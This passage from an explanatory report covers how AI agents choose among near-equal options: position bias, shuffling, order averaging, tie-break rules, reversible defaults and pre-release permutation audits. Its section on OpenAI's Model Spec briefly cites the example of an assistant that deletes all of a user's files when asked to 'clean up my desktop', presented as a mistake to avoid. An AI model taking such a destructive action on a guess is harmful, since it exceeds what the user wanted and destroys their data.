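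Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because it can keep working while the person answers. A shopping agent might ask at once what the stapler is for and compare sellers while it waits. They also prove that no rule that scores each agent separately can always pick the best question for the person to answer next, because answering one question delays the others.

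Their method, which calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. It came within 0.07% of the best possible cost on 864 artificial cases. It also had the lowest average cost in a smaller trial with language-model agents doing procurement tasks. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the designer already knows p and α, which a real designer would have to estimate from past tasks.

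### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, includes guidance on when to ask the user questions. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). According to the spec, the assistant should avoid such mistakes by considering which of its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and asking the user where that would help.

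In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's main document on the values and behaviour of its models, Askell and Carlsmith warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. They write that Claude should "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity".

Both passages leave the threshold to the model's judgement. OpenAI's test comes closer to the rule p × L > c, because it focuses on actions that would be wrong if an assumption were wrong. Neither passage covers a clear request that two products satisfy equally well. Asking the user a question doesn't help in that case, so a designer has to provide another way to choose.

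### Shuffling the options

The simplest way to deal with position effects is to shuffle the list before the agent sees it. This takes almost no effort and keeps any one seller from always benefiting from first place. A shopping agent's developer can do it by extracting the listings as text and reordering them. Converting the page to text isn't enough alone, since Allouah and colleagues found strong position effects in text lists too.

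Shuffling leaves the bias in place but makes its direction random. For example, an agent might rate a steel stapler above a light one by d = 1 and give the first listing a bonus of b = 0.8, as in the near-tie formula. It would buy the steel one 86% of the time when it is listed first and 55% when it is listed second, which averages to 70% with shuffling. Without position bias, it would buy the steel one 73% of the time. The remaining bias does the user little harm here, but it would do more if b were larger.

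Shuffling also discards useful information if the shop had sorted the products by quality. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that it does nothing about a preference for a particular tool or brand.

Elections have long used rotation. Ohio and California rotate the names on ballots so that each candidate gets a similar share of first places, and the advantage of being listed first roughly cancels out over the whole state. A single voter may still pick the first name for no reason. Likewise, rotating the options an agent sees is a remedy for unfairness between sellers, but a poor one for mistakes that hurt a particular user.

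Rotation also keeps each option next to the same neighbours, which can affect the choice. Suppose an agent buys the first acceptable stapler, and the list contains a flimsy one (F) and two good ones (A and B).

| Order of the list | The agent buys |
|---|---|
| F, A, B | A |
| A, B, F | A |
| B, F, A | B |

Each stapler comes first once, but A gets two thirds of the sales because it comes right after the stapler nobody wants. Adding the same three orders in reverse makes the split between A and B even. Using a random order for each visit would also even out the sales over many visits.

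### The browser choice screen of 2010

A shuffle can fail because of a programming mistake. In 2010, after a competition case brought by the European Commission, Microsoft began showing many Windows users in Europe a screen for choosing a web browser. The five leading browsers were supposed to appear in random order. Rob Weir, a software engineer at IBM, ran the code thousands of times and found that the browsers were far from equally likely to appear in each position. When the code ran in Internet Explorer, that browser came last about half the time instead of a fifth.

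The programmers had used a sorting routine and given it a random answer each time it compared two browsers. Sorting routines are designed for consistent answers, and random ones make some orders more likely than others. One common routine takes each item in turn and moves it up the list for as long as the comparison favours it. If a coin decides each comparison, the last item stays last half the time, because it moves only if it wins the first toss.

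A correct method picks the first item at random from the full list, the second at random from those that remain, and so on. Microsoft corrected the screen soon after the error became public.

The mistake would have been easy to catch. In 10,000 fair shuffles of five browsers, each browser should come last 2,000 times, give or take about 40. A count near 5,000 can't be due to chance. Anyone who relies on a shuffle should run this check. They should also shuffle in code, because language models are bad at choosing at random.

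### Asking in several orders

When a single choice matters, a program can use order averaging before it acts. If the program can read the model's probabilities, it can average the log-odds. In the near-tie formula, the log-odds are d + b in one order and d − b in the other, so averaging them gives d and removes a constant position bonus. If the program sees only the choices, it can count them as votes.

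The number of calls depends on how thoroughly the program balances the orders:

| Options | Every option in every place once | Every pair in both orders | All possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 120 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 40,320 |

For the eight staplers, the smallest balanced design therefore needs seven extra calls. A program can avoid most of them by first presenting the options in two very different orders and continuing only if the answers disagree. If they agree on 80% of choices and the program makes six more calls on the rest, the average is 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 calls per choice. The second order should move every option, because reversing a list of nine leaves the fifth where it was, and a model that favours the middle would give the same answer twice.

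Averaging can't create a preference that the model lacks. An agent that always takes the first listing will give each of the eight staplers one vote, so the program still needs a tie-breaker. But it can now detect a tie or near-tie and either ask the user or choose at random.

The method also has to stop before the agent acts, because a program can ask "which one?" eight times but should place only one order. The method is therefore awkward for agents that search, compare and buy in one continuous run.

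### Filtering to adequate options and drawing in code

A designer can have ordinary code make the final selection instead of repeating the model's choice. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed that models can often identify which tools can do a job but still favour one of them. They therefore had a small model, Qwen3-14B, read the request and the list of tools and return only the tools that can do the job. Code then picks one of these at random, and the main model uses it as if no other tool were available.

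This reduced both kinds of bias (a score of 0 means an even split):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool bias | 0.338 | 0.108 |
| Position bias | 0.422 | 0.079 |
| Average | 0.380 | 0.094 |

The researchers tested the filter separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five could do the job. Of the tools the filter returned, 99.6% were adequate, so the random draw would rarely pick an inadequate one. But it returned only 88.6% of the adequate tools, and it returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests.

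Leaving out adequate tools matters most when there are few of them. With two adequate tools, the filter returned both in 54% of cases. The published figures imply that it returned only one in the other 46%, which left the code no choice to make at random. If the filter always dropped the same tool, that tool would get only about 27% of the calls. A biased filter can therefore bring back the problem the random draw was meant to solve, so it is worth shuffling the list before the filter reads it.

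A random draw can also leave the user with a worse product. The tools in this test all did the same job, but staplers differ in quality. If the filter accepts every stapler that scores above 5, and two pass with scores of 9 and 7, a random draw gives the user an average score of 8, while picking the better stapler gives 9. The standard for "adequate" should be strict enough that the user wouldn't care which of the accepted options they get.

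The method adds one call to a small model for each choice, which is cheaper than calling a large one eight times. It suits frequent choices between interchangeable options. For a series of choices between incomparable options, the program should also record the options it rejected, so that a sequence of random draws can't result in a loss.

### Written tie-break rules

With an explicit rule for breaking ties, people can predict and check what an agent will choose. *EgoBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, contains a request to buy the cheapest wine from a particular country priced below 150 yuan. If several wines tie for the lowest price, the agent should add one of each to the cart, so their position doesn't affect the choice. Any such rule assumes something about what the user wants, though, and buying one of each would make no sense for washing machines.

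Askell and Carlsmith generally favour judgement over strict rules, but they think rules make sense where errors are severe, where judgement may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Ties between products on a shopping page often meet the last two conditions, because a product's position sways the model's judgement and the shop controls that position.

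A developer can put a tie-break rule in the prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes applicable instructions from developers and users. But models follow tie-break instructions imperfectly. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, an unrelated user trait still affected many choices after the prompt told the model to take the first option in a tie. If the rule depends on data a program can read, such as price or delivery date, it is safer to have the program apply it.

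It also matters whether the rule benefits the user, as "lowest total price, including delivery" does, or only favors certain sellers, as "first in alphabetical order" does. If a thousand agents follow the same rule, they will all buy from the same seller, which a random draw would avoid. A good compromise is to use a rule for everything the user could care about, then draw at random among the options that are still tied.

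### Defaults that are reversible and low in harm

Every agent needs a default for when it asks the user a question and gets no answer. The designer can choose one that the user can undo, such as saving a draft, reserving a refundable ticket or archiving a file instead of deleting it. If the agent wrongly archives a file, the user loses some time but can still recover it.

The designer should choose this default carefully, because people and agents often keep whatever they are given. Automatic enrolment, for instance, got more employees to save but left some saving at a rate they probably would not have chosen.

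Reversible options have drawbacks. Refundable tickets cost more, archived files take up space, and reserving a ticket keeps someone else from buying it. Doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when an appointment will go to waste unless somebody takes it.

Designers also have to handle defaults that other people have set, such as a pre-ticked warranty. Softening the wording around a default is not a reliable fix, because Montero-Porras and colleagues found that permissive wording made some models more likely to keep an extreme value. A program could instead hide optional pre-filled values until the agent has stated what it wants, then compare those values with the agent's answer. None of the experiments described here tested this on shopping agents, so a team should try it before relying on it.

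### The stapler, worked through

A user writes "buy a good stapler", and the page shows eight. The agent first checks the user's previous orders and finds nothing useful. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that its first choice would be the wrong kind, perhaps because the stapler is for a travel bag. Asking the user a question would take attention worth about $1.

If the sale is final, a user who gets the wrong stapler loses the full $12. The expected loss is 0.2 × $12 = $2.40, so the agent should ask. If the user can return the stapler with about $3 of trouble, the expected loss is 0.2 × $3 = $0.60, so the agent should buy without asking. Returnable staplers are available, so the agent considers only those.

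The program then keeps only staplers that can fasten 20 sheets, have a rating of at least 4 and cost no more than $15. Four staplers pass. A written rule selects the lowest total price, and two sellers tie at $11.50, so the code picks one at random. The agent tells the user what it bought, that it assumed ordinary office use, and how long the user has to return it. The user didn't have to answer any questions, and neither seller had an advantage from its place on the page.

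### A clinic appointment, worked through

The same steps lead to a different decision when the stakes are higher. Suppose an agent manages a clinic's waiting list, and a patient cancels a scan at nine tomorrow. Two other patients could take the slot. Both referrals are marked "urgent", and the agent finds no reason to favour either.

The tie may not be real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a nurse who read both files would rank one patient clearly higher. Even if the clinic put the harm of delaying the wrong patient at only $1,000, the expected loss would be $100, while two minutes of the nurse's time would cost a few dollars. The agent should hold the appointment and ask the nurse, presenting the two files in random order because the order can influence the nurse too.

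The agent should also check whether it has to choose. If the clinic can open a second slot the same morning, both patients can get their scans.

If there is only one slot and the nurse judges the two patients equally urgent, the one who has waited longest goes first under the clinic's written rule. If both joined the list on the same day, the code draws a name at random and records the draw, and the other patient gets the next free place. The draw is used because an alphabetical rule, though just as quick, would put the same people last every time.

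The agent also needs a deadline. An empty slot helps neither patient, so if the nurse hasn't replied by three o'clock, the agent should pass the decision to the doctor on duty while there is still time to call someone. It shouldn't judge medical need itself.

### Matching the remedy to the choice

The five kinds of weak or missing preference call for different remedies, and the stakes determine how much each one is worth spending on.

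| Why the choice is open | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equally good | Draw in code | Written rule, then a recorded draw |
| The agent has a weak preference | Shuffle and accept the result | Ask the model in several orders; a person decides if the answers differ |
| The options are incomparable | Draw once and remember what was refused | Ask the user which consideration matters more |
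| The agent hasn't compared them properly | Allow more reasoning | Require the agent to inspect every option |
| The user has an unstated preference | Use a profile and choose something returnable | Ask, and hold the action until the answer comes |

An agent often can't tell which row describes its situation. The clinic example suggests that it should look for a missing fact before treating the choice as a tie, and break the tie only if searching and asking turn up nothing.

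### A permutation audit before release

A team can measure most of these problems before its agent makes real purchases. The basic method is a swap test that presents the options in many different orders instead of two. The audit needs at least four sets of tasks, because an agent that does well on one set can still fail on another.

| Set of tasks | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| Identical options | Chooses each position equally often, or answers "either" |
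| Different but equally good options | Doesn't let the order decide which seller wins overall |
| One option better by a modest amount | Chooses it in every order |
| A missing fact that matters, mixed with complete requests | Asks about the first kind and not the second |

*Toolflation* (2026), a study of how sellers describe their tools to agents, has a useful design for the individual trials. Every question starts a new session, so earlier choices can't influence later ones. The tools appear in a new random order under random code names, and the agent sees no vendor names or usage counts. An audit can start this way and then restore the real names to measure how much of a preference comes from the brand.

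Random orders and balanced rotations both work in practice. When Blankenstein and colleagues compared them on GPT-3.5, no tool's share of the choices differed by more than about ten percentage points between the two methods. Rotations need fewer trials to cover every position. Designers should add reversed rotations in case the agent stops at the first acceptable option. They should also vary labels, defaults and wording separately, since a test of order can't detect their effects.

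The number of trials matters because even a perfectly fair agent will look biased in a small audit. Suppose the agent chooses at random among eight identical listings, and the team measures how far its choices are from an even split, using the same score as Blankenstein and colleagues. Chance alone gives a score of about 0.12 after 80 trials and about 0.04 after 800. The team should therefore compare its result with the score of a simulated fair agent for the same number of trials, not with zero.

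Designers should also set limits before they see the results. For instance, they might require the agent to choose the better option in 95% of trials in every position, and to ask needless questions on no more than 5% of complete requests. The limits should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

The audit has to cover the whole system, with the same temperature, prompt and page format that users will get. If the product filters the options and draws from them in code, the team should count final purchases as well as the model's answers, and test the shuffle separately.

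A passed audit applies only to the version the team tested. During the work on BiasBusters, DeepSeek's choices varied strangely between runs because the model had been updated under the same name, and the researchers had to repeat the runs. A team that relies on someone else's model should record the exact version where the provider reveals it, and run a shorter audit on a schedule even when nothing appears to have changed.
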